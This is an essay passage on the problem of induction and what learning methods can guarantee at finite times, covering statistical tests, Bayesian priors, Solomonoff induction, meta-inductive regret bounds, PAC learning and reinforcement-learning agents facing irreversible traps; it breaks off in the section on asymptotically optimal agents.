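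The question of whether the coin is exactly fair has no such deadline. One consistent method is to answer "fair" if the share of heads in *n* tosses is within 1/∛*n* of one half, or within 0.1 after 1,000 tosses and 0.01 after a million. If the coin is fair, the share typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√*n*). This difference shrinks faster than the 1/∛*n* margin, so the answer becomes ever more likely to be "fair". If the coin is unfair, the margin eventually becomes smaller than the coin's bias, and the answer becomes ever more likely to be "not fair".

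How long this takes depends on the bias. Even with a test designed for the purpose, it takes about 32,500 tosses to tell a fair coin from one with *p* = 0.51 or *p* = 0.49 if we accept a 5 percent chance of each kind of error. The test classifies the coin as fair if the share of heads is between 0.4946 and 0.5054. A bias one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many tosses, so a coin that is off by 0.001 takes about 3.25 million, and one that is off by 0.0001 takes about 325 million. Since the bias can be as small as you like, no sample size is enough for every unfair coin.

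A better test would not help, because in a million tosses a coin with *p* = 0.50001 produces on average only ten more heads than a fair coin, while chance typically shifts the number by about 500. Any set of results therefore has nearly the same probability with either coin. A method that has a 95 percent chance of classifying the fair coin as fair has at least a 94 percent chance of classifying the other one as fair too.

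Identification in chance is therefore a pointwise guarantee, and it again holds whatever answers the method gives at the beginning. A statistician who answers arbitrarily for the first trillion tosses and then switches to the cube-root rule still has a consistent method.

### Reversals in chance

Counting changes of mind ruled out some conduct of this kind in the raven and emerald examples. Genin found a counterpart for random data, based on a method's chance of giving the true answer. A *chance reversal* occurs when this chance falls as the sample grows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a manufacturer's method has a 90 percent chance of detecting that a vaccine works with 1,000 patients, but only an 80 percent chance with 1,500. The larger, more expensive trial is therefore less likely to replicate a correct result.

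Commonly used statistical methods have such reversals, which are difficult to avoid altogether. Genin therefore asks only that they stay below some threshold, such as five percentage points. The Stanford Encyclopedia's formula limits the drop from one observation to the next, so many small drops could add up. Lin describes a stronger limit on the drop from any sample size to any larger one.

The stronger limit restricts a method from the first toss. Suppose that after 100 tosses a consistent method has a 30 percent chance of calling a fair coin unfair. It then has almost the same chance of correctly calling a coin unfair when that coin's bias is sufficiently tiny. Because the method is consistent, it must eventually become, say, 99 percent likely to call the fair coin fair. If the other coin's bias is tiny enough, the method is then almost as likely to call that coin fair too, so its chance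 of giving the true answer about that coin has fallen from about 30 percent to about 1 percent. A method that limits all reversals to five points can therefore never have more than a 5 percent chance of calling a fair coin unfair, at any sample size.

Statisticians already use such a limit, the significance level, and usually set it at 5 percent by convention. In a 2015 talk, Genin and Kelly reinterpreted it as a tolerance for reversals. They also ran simulations in which a method had to decide which of two averages differed from zero. A method that gave every model the same prior probability and chose the most probable one after seeing the data had up to a 20 percent chance of choosing a needlessly complex answer. Giving simpler models higher prior probabilities reduced this to 7 percent.

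As with changes of mind, nothing here limits how long a method may wait. A statistician can answer "fair" for the first trillion tosses regardless of the data. During those tosses, she never calls a fair coin unfair. If the coin is unfair, her chance of giving the true answer starts at zero, so it cannot fall.

### Asking for the best guarantee available

Lin draws a general policy from such examples. We should rank the ways in which a method can converge and require the highest one that any method can achieve for the question at hand. For the ravens, he considers three:

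1. Uniform convergence, with one deadline for every world.
2. Pointwise convergence with *stability*, which means that the method never lets go of the true answer once it has given it.
3. Pointwise convergence alone.

No method can achieve the first, so Lin requires the second. This requirement, like the requirement to avoid regressive changes of mind, rules out ever answering "some raven is white" after seeing only black ravens.

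Lin replies to Carnap that stability restricts the long run and the short run jointly, and compares this to a guest at a party who may drink or drive but not both. If she has to drive, she must not drink. Likewise, if a method has to converge and be stable, there are some answers it must not give now.

The policy also applies where no method can converge to the truth in every world. The usual raven question leaves out white ravens that nobody would ever observe. *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) includes them. A world where every raven is black then produces the same data as a world where a demon hides a white one, so no method can be right in both.

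Lin ranks nine combinations of where a method converges and how. Four are achievable, and the highest of these requires stable convergence "almost everywhere", in as large a set of worlds as possible. Only methods that eventually generalize from black ravens achieve it. A method that never generalizes fails in every world where all ravens are black, while one that eventually generalizes fails only in worlds with a hidden white raven. Those worlds are a negligible part of the worlds where "some raven is white" is true, because after any run of black ravens a white one could still appear in plain view.

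This is a good answer to the critic who asks for the impossible, but it depends on the ranking. Lin's thesis leaves the correct ranking open, and someone who cares more about prompt answers than stable ones could order the list differently. Stability, like a limit on changes of mind, also allows a method to go any finite time without giving an answer.

### Certain to converge

The methods so far output an answer or an estimate. A *Bayesian* learner instead gives each hypothesis a probability, called the *prior*, before seeing any data. It revises this probability after each observation by the rules of probability, and the revised probability is called the *posterior*.

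Take a learner who gives probability 1/2 to "all ravens are black", 1/4 to the first white raven being number 1, 1/8 to its being number 2, and so on. After *n* black ravens, the posterior for "all black" is

> 1/(1 + 2<sup>−*n*</sup>),

which is 0.999 after ten. If a white raven appears, the posterior drops to 0 and stays there. This learner converges to the truth in every world considered.

A well-known theorem extends part of this result to any hypothesis about the data sequence, apart from some that are too irregular to have a probability. It assumes that the prior is *countably additive*, meaning that if infinitely many possibilities exclude one another and we can number them, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Under this assumption, the learner is certain in advance that the posterior will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

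But this certainty depends on the learner's own prior. Suppose a second learner gives "all ravens are black" a prior of 0. No number of black ravens will raise it, so if all ravens are black, this learner never finds out. The theorem still holds because the learner gave that world no probability. With hidden white ravens, a learner can fail to find the truth without ruling out any world that the data could support. Black ravens never change the odds between "all black" and "one is hidden", so those odds stay as they were in the prior. Lin notes that requiring certainty of convergence is too weak to exclude priors that favour the hidden raven.

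In 1963 the statistician David Freedman studied a stricter standard, under which the posterior must have a high chance of converging whichever hypothesis under consideration is true. Lin points out that this standard is surprisingly demanding in some problems, such as curve fitting, where it implies a version of Ockham's razor. For the coin, it requires little more than a prior that doesn't rule out any value of *p*.

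### The prior takes over the short run

The most convenient priors for a coin are the *Beta* priors. A learner with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts as if they had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After *m* heads in *n* tosses, their estimate of *p* is

> (*a* + *m*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of *p* alike, gives Laplace's rule. Beta(900000, 100000) is the prior of someone who is almost certain that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. Suppose both learners watch a coin that lands heads exactly one time in ten:

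| Tosses so far | Estimate with Beta(1, 1) | Estimate with Beta(900000, 100000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 79,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

After 100 heads in 1,000 tosses, the second learner's estimate has fallen only from 0.9000 to 0.8992. Yet this learner breaks no rule of probability, rules out no value of *p* between 0 and 1, and converges to the truth. Starting with more imaginary tosses could make the delay as long as we like.

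Most Bayesians would reply that such a prior is fine for someone who has actually seen a million tosses of this coin and absurd for anyone else. This reply is sensible, but it doesn't rely on convergence. Carnap's problem of choosing among convergent rules has become one of choosing among priors.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if one learner gives positive probability only to events that another also gives positive probability, the first is certain that their forecasts will *merge*. The two coin watchers meet this condition in both directions, so each is certain that they will eventually agree. Their choice of priors still matters at toss 1,000, when one estimates 0.90 and the other 0.10.

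Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, ask which individual sequences lead forecasts to merge, instead of how probable merging is. They show that two standard notions of a random sequence can be defined by the merging of forecasts for the next observation, if the disagreements add up to a finite total. A finite total allows only finitely many disagreements above any given size, but it does not determine when the last one occurs.

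### Belot's charge of immodesty

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that a Bayesian's certainty of reaching the truth is a defect. Suppose a learner gives a prior of 1/2 to the hypothesis that a coin will land heads only finitely many times. The learner divides that probability so that every sequence with finitely many heads gets some of it, and otherwise believes that the coin is fair.

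An adversary can show tails until the posterior rises above 0.9, which must happen because the sequence in which tails continue for ever has positive probability. The adversary then shows an ordinary-looking mixture of heads and tails until the posterior falls below 0.1, goes back to tails, and repeats this cycle for ever. Heads therefore appear infinitely often, so the hypothesis is false, but its posterior keeps rising above 0.9.

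No method can answer this question correctly in the limit on every sequence, so failing on some sequence is not in itself a fault. Belot objects to the learner's certainty that it won't fail. After any run of tosses, some continuation brings another swing. Topologists call a set of sequences with this structure typical and treat its complement as negligible. The learner fails on a typical set of sequences but assigns that set probability 0.

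Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that typicality in this sense is a poor guide to what a modest person should expect. After any beginning, a long enough run of heads brings the share of heads above 99 percent, and a long enough run of tails then brings it below 1 percent, so in a typical sequence the share swings between these extremes forever. Anyone who believes a coin is fair also dismisses such sequences, and few people would call that arrogant. I think this is a strong reply to a demand that everyone take typical sets seriously.

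It is weaker against the version of Belot's complaint that Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart defended in 2019. In that version, the complaint is that Bayesianism rules out modesty even for people who want it.

Adam Elga pointed out in 2016 that the prohibition comes from countable additivity. Suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to "some raven is white" but probability 0 to each particular position for the first white raven. The probabilities of the positions then add up to 0 instead of 1/2, which countable additivity forbids but ordinary *finite additivity* allows. However many black ravens the learner sees, it still gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 1/2, so if all ravens are black, it never finds out. The learner gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 in advance.

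This is modest, but it means learning nothing from black ravens. It also shows how much countable additivity assumes. A countably additive learner must be nearly sure that the first white raven, if there is one, will appear before some definite number of ravens has been observed, and Hume would have wanted a reason for being so sure.

### A deadline by the learner's own lights

The same assumption gives Bayesians a kind of deadline. The first raven learner gives a probability of only about 0.0005 to the first white raven coming after number 10. In all other worlds, the posterior is within 0.001 of the truth from the tenth raven on. Probability theorists call this *almost-uniform convergence*. We first exclude a group of worlds with as small a total probability as we like, and each margin then has a single deadline that holds in all the remaining worlds. Every countably additive prior converges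 in this way.

Nielsen claimed in 2021 that two conditions determine exactly which finitely additive priors guarantee almost-uniform convergence to the truth. In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026), Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe prove that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They construct a prior that meets both conditions and makes the learner certain of converging. For any one margin of error, the learner can set aside a low-probability set of worlds and name a deadline for coming within that margin in all the others. But a smaller margin may require setting aside different worlds, and no single low-probability set works for every margin, as almost-uniform convergence requires.

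Khan and colleagues take no side in the dispute about modesty, but they prove that some priors converge almost uniformly without being countably additive. A learner who gives up countable additivity can therefore doubt that they will reach the truth, but does not have to.

Even where this deadline exists, it is only as reliable as the prior. The learner with the Beta(900000, 100000) prior is more than 99.9 percent certain, before the first toss, that their estimate is within 0.001 of the truth, so by their own standard they have already met the deadline. But if the coin lands heads one time in ten, their estimate of 0.9 is wrong by 0.8.

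### Solomonoff's universal predictor

A Beta prior covers only independent tosses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed priors that cover every pattern a computer program could generate. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) begins with the simplest version, in which a predictor gives a positive weight to every computable probability distribution over sequences of 0s and 1s, predicts with their weighted average, and updates the weights as data come in. If one of these distributions generates the data, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1.

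This predictor also has a guarantee at finite times. If a distribution has weight *w*, the mixture gives every finite sequence at least *w* times the probability that the distribution gives it. Suppose a program with weight 2<sup>−100</sup> prints a fixed sequence, such as the binary digits of π. The mixture then gives every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>. Each time the mixture gives the actual next digit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the whole beginning falls by at least half, so this can happen no more than 100 times.

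For random data, the expected total error has a similar limit. If we square the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities at each step and add up the squares over infinitely many steps, the expected total is at most ½ ln(1/*w*), or about 35 for the same weight.

These limits apply to the number and size of the errors but not to when they occur. A short program can print a trillion 0s followed by 1s forever. After the trillionth 0, the predictor will confidently and wrongly predict another 0.

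The limits also depend on the weights. Solomonoff derived these from the lengths of programs on a *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other, and gave shorter programs more weight. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. Suppose we build a machine on which every program except one needs an extra million bits. If that program keeps giving a probability of 0.1 to what actually happens while another gives it 0.9, each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the better program by nine. It still takes about 315,000 observations to make up for the extra million bits, so solving the short-run problem now depends on choosing a suitable machine.

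No one can run the predictor either. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence by always choosing a next digit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. That computable predictor never converges on this sequence, so a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence cannot itself be computable.

Solomonoff's later admirers, following a more rigorous version by Leonid Levin, treat it as an ideal to approximate. A program can compute approximations to each prediction that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell in general how close the current one is, and the next may be worse. To get a prediction today, we have to stop the calculation at some point, and with any computable stopping rule we lose the guarantee of success on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg adds that the theory gives us no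 way to judge which approximations are better in the shorter term. For any computable method, we can choose a machine on which that method counts as an approximation to the ideal.

### Logical induction

People are also uncertain about mathematics, for example about a digit of π that nobody has calculated. *Logical Induction* (2016) is about computable ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements while a slower process proves theorems. Each probability acts as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and traders buy and sell these tickets every day. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

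A logical inductor's price for every statement converges, its price for every provable statement approaches one dollar, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If efficient traders can't find a pattern in a series of digits, the price of a ticket on any particular value approaches ten cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated yet.

None of this determines the price of any statement on a given day, and there is no useful bound on how soon the prices become reasonable. If the first trillion days of a logical inductor's prices are replaced with arbitrary ones, the result is still a logical inductor. Trades on those days involve only finitely many tickets, so they can add only a finite amount to a trader's profits. A trader could make unlimited profits only from later trades, at the original prices.

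## Guarantees at finite times: regret against a pool of predictors

A forecaster can have a guarantee at a finite time without trusting a prior if she aims to do nearly as well as the best of the methods she can consult, rather than to get close to the truth. Her *regret* is her total loss so far minus that of the best method. Since about 1990, computer scientists have found rules that keep her average regret below a known bound at any finite time, whatever the data.

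The philosopher Gerhard Schurz built a defence of induction on their results. He calls it *meta-induction* because it applies induction to the track records of methods. *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (Schurz 2008) claims that meta-induction predicts nearly as well as the best accessible method in every possible world, including worlds with clairvoyants. Reichenbach had said that an inductivist could learn to trust a clairvoyant with a good record. *Reichenbach's best alternative account to the problem of induction* (Schurz 2021) recounts Brian Skyrms's objection that this doesn't show that the inductivist could then predict as well as the clairvoyant.

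### Why copying the leader fails

A forecaster who copies whichever method has done best lately can do worse than every method being copied. Suppose one method always predicts rain and another never does. If wet and dry days alternate, each method is right half the time, but a forecaster who copies the one that was right the day before is wrong every day after the first.

Other ways of picking a favourite have the same weakness. An adversary who controls the weather can make every yes-or-no prediction wrong, however the forecaster arrives at it. One of the two constant methods, always yes or always no, will still be right at least half the time, so the forecaster's average regret will be at least one half.

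If the forecaster may hedge by choosing any number between 0 and 1, an adversary can no longer make her completely wrong every day while one of the methods does well.

### The weighting rule

Suppose she can consult *K* methods. The standard rule has three steps:

1. Before the first round, give every method a weight of 1.
2. In each round, forecast the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.
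3. After the event, give each method a loss between 0 and 1, and multiply its weight by e<sup>−*η* × loss</sup>.

If method *i* has a total loss of *L<sub>i</sub>* so far and now forecasts *p<sub>i</sub>*, her forecast is

> Σ e<sup>−*ηL<sub>i</sub>*</sup> *p<sub>i</sub>* / Σ e<sup>−*ηL<sub>i</sub>*</sup>.

The number *η* determines how quickly she reduces the weight of methods that do badly. If she knows there will be *n* rounds, she can set it to √(8 ln *K* / *n*), which is about 0.43 for ten methods and 100 rounds. At that value, a method whose total loss is 6 higher than another's has about one thirteenth of the other's weight.

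The loss can be the distance between the forecast and the event, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry one. Other measures also work if they are *convex* in the forecast, meaning that the loss of the average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their losses.

On 100 alternating days, starting with a wet one, this rule forecasts 0.50 and 0.56 in turn. Its average loss is about 0.53, against 0.50 for each of the two constant methods.

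### The bound and its proof

After *n* rounds, her average regret is at most

> √(ln *K* / (2*n*)).

With ten methods, this is 0.107 after 100 rounds and 0.034 after 1,000, if she set *η* for that number of rounds.

The proof follows the total weight of all the methods, which starts at *K*. By convexity and a standard inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, a round in which she loses *ℓ* multiplies the total by at most e<sup>−*ηℓ* + *η*²/8</sup>. If her losses add up to *L*, the total at the end is therefore at most *K*e<sup>−*ηL* + *nη*²/8</sup>. But it can't be less than the weight of the best method alone, which is e<sup>−*ηL*\*</sup> if that method has lost *L*\*. Taking logarithms gives

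> *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *K*)/*η* + *nη*/8.

With her choice of *η*, the two terms on the right are equal and add up to √(*n* ln *K* / 2). Dividing by *n* gives the bound.

This proof requires no assumption about how the events came about. They may be random, follow a pattern or come from an adversary who knows her rule. She can do badly only if every method she consults does badly too. The guarantee is therefore uniform, with the same deadline for every data sequence.

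She pays a little more if she doesn't know how long she will be forecasting. Schurz gives a version that lowers *η* as the rounds go by and keeps average regret below 1.78√(ln *K* / *n*). His earlier rule, which weights each method by how much better than her it has done so far, has a limit of √(*K*/*n*). For ten methods, the limits are:

| Rule | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
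| Exponential weights, number of rounds known | 0.107 | 0.034 |
| Exponential weights, number of rounds unknown | 0.27 | 0.085 |
| Weights based on past regret | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The gap widens with more methods. For 1,000 methods and 1,000 rounds, the last rule's limit is 1, which guarantees nothing, while the first rule's is 0.059.

Some ways of measuring loss allow much better limits on regret. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* discusses one of these, *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this loss, a Bayesian who gives ten methods equal prior probabilities has a total regret of at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however long she continues. With *η* = 1, her posterior probabilities are the weights above, so Bayesian forecasting is a special case of the weighting rule.

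### Yes or no

Averaging suits forecasts better than actions, since many actions, such as boarding an aircraft, can't be done in part. One solution is to choose "yes" with probability 0.7 when the forecast is 0.7. The bound then holds only on average over these random choices. Schurz objects that this method also assumes that events don't depend on which option is randomly chosen.

He prefers a group of meta-inductivists who divide the answers, so that seven out of ten predict rain. The group's average success is then close to that of the best method. This helps a community that shares its gains and losses, but an individual member may still do badly. Sterkenburg prefers a single forecaster who gives probabilities, which requires neither a group nor rounding. That is the simplest solution, but it leaves open how the forecaster should act on a forecast of 0.7 when she has only one decision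 to make.

### What the bound rules out

Suppose that 90 of 100 balls are red and that one of ten methods always forecasts 0.9 for red. That method's average loss is 0.18, so the meta-inductivist's average loss is at most 0.287, whatever order the balls appear in. A person who always forecasts 0.1 has an average loss of 0.82. Someone could forecast this way for the first 100 draws, or the first trillion, and still converge in the limit, but they would violate the regret bound.

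An auditor can check the bound from a record, but can't check convergence that way. If a forecaster's total loss after 100 rounds exceeds that of the best of ten methods by more than 10.8, the forecaster did not follow the rule.

However, the bound limits absurd forecasts without ruling them out. A total regret of 10.7 allows ten completely absurd forecasts in 100 rounds. The number allowed rises to 33 in 1,000 rounds and 339 in 100,000, but it is a shrinking share of the rounds. For a single round, the formula gives a limit of 1.07, which is more than the maximum possible loss.

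Briesen therefore goes too far in claiming that only one variant of meta-induction is optimal in the short run. Several weighting rules have bounds of this kind, and their forecasts can differ. Sterkenburg considers requiring the smallest possible worst-case regret, which would narrow the choice further. He also notes that the choice hardly matters when one method has done far better than the rest, because every good weighting rule then forecasts almost exactly what that method does.

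### A guarantee relative to the pool

Anyone who noticed the pattern on the alternating days could predict the weather perfectly. The meta-inductivist's average loss is 0.53, slightly worse than if she had forecast 0.5 every day. Her forecasts were bad because her pool contained two bad methods, but her regret guarantee still holds. The comparison also treats the events as fixed, ignoring that a different forecast might have led to different events.

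Some such restriction is unavoidable because, by Putnam's argument, every method fails on some sequence that another method predicts correctly. Schurz's theorem avoids this difficulty only because the meta-inductivist can see the other method's forecasts before making her own.

Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative-Justification solve Hume's Problem?*, objects that meta-induction no longer works against infinitely many methods. Even a large finite pool can show why. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of *n* wet or dry days. If the pool contains a method that predicts each sequence, one method will be right every day. The bound is then √((ln 2)/2), or about 0.59, however large *n* is. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 does better than that without using the pool.

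With unequal starting weights, the pool can include infinitely many methods. Sterkenburg shows in his chapter on Solomonoff that, with logarithmic loss, total regret relative to a method is at most minus the natural logarithm of its starting weight. For a method that starts with one millionth of the total weight, the bound is 13.8. But infinitely many positive weights can add up to 1 only if some are arbitrarily small, so no single bound holds for all the methods. The guarantee therefore depends on which method turns out to be best, and choosing the weights raises Carnap's problem again.

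One can also reply that a defender of science has to answer only the methods people have proposed, and at any time there are finitely many of these. But people keep proposing more. In a companion paper subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz's defence needs a guarantee for an expanding pool.

Schurz answers that his theorem extends to a growing pool if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. This is plausible, since the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. Going from ten methods to a million multiplies the number of methods by 100,000 but the bound by only about two and a half.

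A newcomer still needs a starting record. One solution is to assign it the meta-inductivist's own losses for the rounds it missed, so that the comparison begins when it arrives. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist's total loss from then on is at most 34 higher than the newcomer's. This difference is small per round if the newcomer arrives early, but if only 100 rounds remain, she may lose an average of about a third of a point more per round than the newcomer.

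### From the best record to the next forecast

The argument so far supports consulting methods according to their records, but it doesn't yet support ordinary induction, which Schurz calls *object-induction* because it concerns events rather than methods. He adds the empirical premise that object-induction has been the most successful method to date. A meta-inductivist will therefore give it the most weight, and we should use it too. He argues that appealing to past success is no longer circular, because the mathematics has already justified judging methods by their records.

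Sterkenburg accepts much of this but finds gaps between the two steps. A forecaster can give a method the most weight without following it closely. Suppose she has science and 999 rivals in her pool over 1,000 rounds, which gives an *η* of about 0.235. If every rival's total loss is 20 higher than science's, science has 110 times the weight of each rival but only a tenth of the total weight. If the rivals agree with one another, her forecast will be close to theirs. With a lead of 40, science has 92 percent of the weight. The empirical premise must therefore be the stronger claim that science has done much better than its rivals.

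Even then, Sterkenburg argues, we are justified in following science only "for now", because another method might do better later and the meta-inductivist would then switch to it. He still considers this result important because much of the interest of Hume's problem lies in whether to prefer science to horoscopes today. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) responds by extending his defence from single predictions to general claims.

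I think a version of Goodman's riddle causes more trouble. Suppose someone adds a method that copied science's forecasts until today and will forecast the opposite from tomorrow. It gets the same weight as science because it has the same record. If science gives an event tomorrow a probability of 0.9, the rival gives it 0.1, and their average is 0.5. The regret bound still holds, because the meta-inductivist will soon find out which of the two does better. But the bound gives her no reason to prefer science's forecast for tomorrow.

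Schurz sets Goodman's riddle aside by allowing only events described in qualitative terms, as Carnap proposed. Sterkenburg considers this weak and suggests treating science, however we describe it, as a single method that competes with the alternatives people have actually proposed. Nobody seriously proposes the copycat, so it isn't in the pool. This is a reasonable way to choose a pool, but it doesn't follow from the regret bound, and without it the argument from past success to tomorrow's forecast fails.

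### The straight rule for methods

Briesen offers a simpler way to save Reichenbach's argument. He calls a method reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, say 0.8. To find reliable methods, we apply the straight rule to their records of hits and misses. The rule's estimate of a reliable method's success will eventually stay above 0.8, and if no reliable method exists, nobody can find one.

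This repairs the part of Reichenbach's table that a clairvoyant could undermine, because under Briesen's definition she is reliable only if the frequency of her successes converges to a limit. For a forecaster whose success rate swings between 0.81 and 0.99 forever, Briesen suggests either accepting that she isn't reliable or weakening the definition to require only that the rate stay within a band.

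Like Schurz, Briesen then adds that science has the best record. He thinks his version is easier to explain to people who distrust science, doesn't require forecasts to be numbers that can be averaged, and supports science as a method instead of only its next prediction. He also thinks it covers general laws, because we can prefer the method that has produced the fewest false ones. But a false law may not have been refuted yet. If a method predicts that emeralds will turn blue in a thousand years, we can't count that as an error until then.

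Briesen admits that his proposal brings back the dependence on the long run and the problem of choosing among convergent rules. Suppose science has been right 90 percent of the time and a horoscope 30 percent. Someone who uses the upside-down rule for the first million predictions rates science at 0.1 and the horoscope at 0.7, so they follow the horoscope. The proposal therefore moves the short-run problem from events to methods without solving it, and Briesen concedes that Schurz's bounds give Schurz a decisive advantage here.

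### A deadline from random sampling

Meta-induction can offer a guarantee at finite times because it guarantees only success relative to a pool of predictors. Statisticians can guarantee a low error rate in absolute terms, but they need an assumption about where the data come from. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a standard now known as *probably approximately correct* learning, which requires a learner to have a high probability of finding a hypothesis with a low error rate.

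Suppose a botanist has 1,000 hypotheses about which mushrooms are poisonous, one of which is always correct. She examines mushrooms drawn independently from some source and then adopts any hypothesis that has classified all of them correctly. She wants to be 95 percent confident that the hypothesis she adopts will misclassify at most 5 percent of further mushrooms from the same source.

A hypothesis with a higher error rate classifies a random mushroom correctly with a probability below 0.95. The probability that it survives *n* independent examples is therefore below e<sup>−0.05*n*</sup>. At most 999 hypotheses are that bad, so the probability that any of them survives is below 1,000 × e<sup>−0.05*n*</sup>. This is at most 0.05 once *n* reaches

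> (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/0.05 ≈ 198.1,

so 199 examples are enough. The number is the same whichever hypothesis is perfect and whichever mushrooms are common.

She can drop the assumption that one hypothesis is perfect if she examines more mushrooms. After about 2,120, she can be 95 percent confident that the observed error rate of each of the 1,000 hypotheses is within five percentage points of its true rate. If all of them are bad, she will probably find that out, whereas a regret bound does not show whether any hypothesis in the pool is good.

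The botanist can't drop the assumption about sampling so easily. Her bound covers only mushrooms from the source she sampled, whereas a meta-inductivist's bound holds however the source changes. If she collected all 199 mushrooms in one valley, her bound doesn't apply to the next valley. Similarly, a sample of emeralds taken before 2100 doesn't help her choose between green and grue, because the guarantee covers only other emeralds examined before that date.

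## Agents whose early actions cannot be undone

The botanist learns by looking at mushrooms, so after a wrong guess she only has to correct her notebook. If she had to learn by eating them, one wrong guess could kill her. An action can change what the learner is able to see, earn or do afterwards, sometimes permanently, whereas an estimate doesn't change how a coin lands. An agent that acts on its guesses may therefore have a great deal to lose, unlike the fisherman whom Reichenbach could advise to cast his net because he had nothing to lose.

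### Two levers

Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers in every round. In one possible world, the left lever pays 1 each time, but the right lever jams the machine, which then pays 0 forever whatever the agent does. In the other world, the levers are the other way round. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a pair of worlds like this to show that no algorithm can guarantee good results in both. Even if the agent plays perfectly after its first pull, its total reward after 1,000 rounds is:

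| First pull | Right lever jams the machine | Left lever jams the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,000 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1,000 |
| Decided by a fair coin | 500 on average | 500 on average |

A biased coin raises the average in one world only by lowering it in the other.

The jammed machine is a *trap*, which Kosoy defines as a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time once the agent reaches it. Regret here is the reward the best policy would have earned from the start, minus what the agent earned. After a million rounds with a jammed machine, the regret is a million.

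More learning doesn't help an agent that has already jammed the machine. The first payment reveals which world the agent is in, so after one round it can identify the lever that was the trap. That meets the strongest guarantee in the learning theorists' hierarchy, a decision by a fixed deadline, but the agent can no longer act on the answer.

Reichenbach's argument therefore does not extend to agents whose early actions cannot be undone. The straight rule finds a limiting frequency whenever any method does. With the levers, no single policy succeeds in both worlds, although each world has one that does. The proof for the straight rule relies on every method facing the same tosses, but an agent's choice of lever changes what it faces later. The regret bounds for forecasters have the same limitation because they compare methods on the same weather.

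### Optimal from where it stands

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a standard of success in the limit for agents. Let *V<sub>t</sub>* be the agent's expected future reward at time *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1 and with later rewards usually counting for less. Let *V*\*<sub>*t*</sub> be the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from the same point. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, in every one of them,

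> *V*\*<sub>*t*</sub> − *V<sub>t</sub>* → 0 as *t* → ∞.

An agent is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time approaches 0. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. For example, an agent that makes mistakes only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds.

Both values are calculated from the agent's actual position. Once the machine has jammed, the best attainable reward and the agent's reward are both 0, so the gap is 0 from the second round on. An agent that pulls left first and then keeps to whichever lever can still give a reward is strongly asymptotically optimal in both worlds, although it gets all the available reward in one and none in the other. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into a "hell" it can't leave counts as optimal, and they think this is unavoidable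 for learning algorithms in environments with traps. Leike and Hutter (2015) add in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that walking into traps is a way to achieve weak asymptotic optimality, because the best policy inside a trap may be very simple.

For finite classes of deterministic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) limits the number of steps at which an agent's prospects are clearly worse than the best attainable from its current position. Counting bad steps this way doesn't remove the difficulty, because jamming the machine counts as only one. Every later step is compared with the best the agent can still do with a jammed machine.

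The trick of replacing the beginning works here too, at least if the class contains every computable environment and the agent discounts each round by the same factor. We can choose the first trillion actions arbitrarily, then run an asymptotically optimal agent as if it had just been switched on. What remains of a computable environment after those actions is itself a computable environment, so the combined agent is still asymptotically optimal. A bad beginning only delayed success for convergent estimates, but here it may destroy any chance of success, even though the agent still meets the definition of asymptotic optimality.

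The standard is nevertheless hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent that explores at random, with a probability that shrinks to zero, and proves that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 if it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

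### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in any stochastically computable environment will, under an assumption about the true environment, be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

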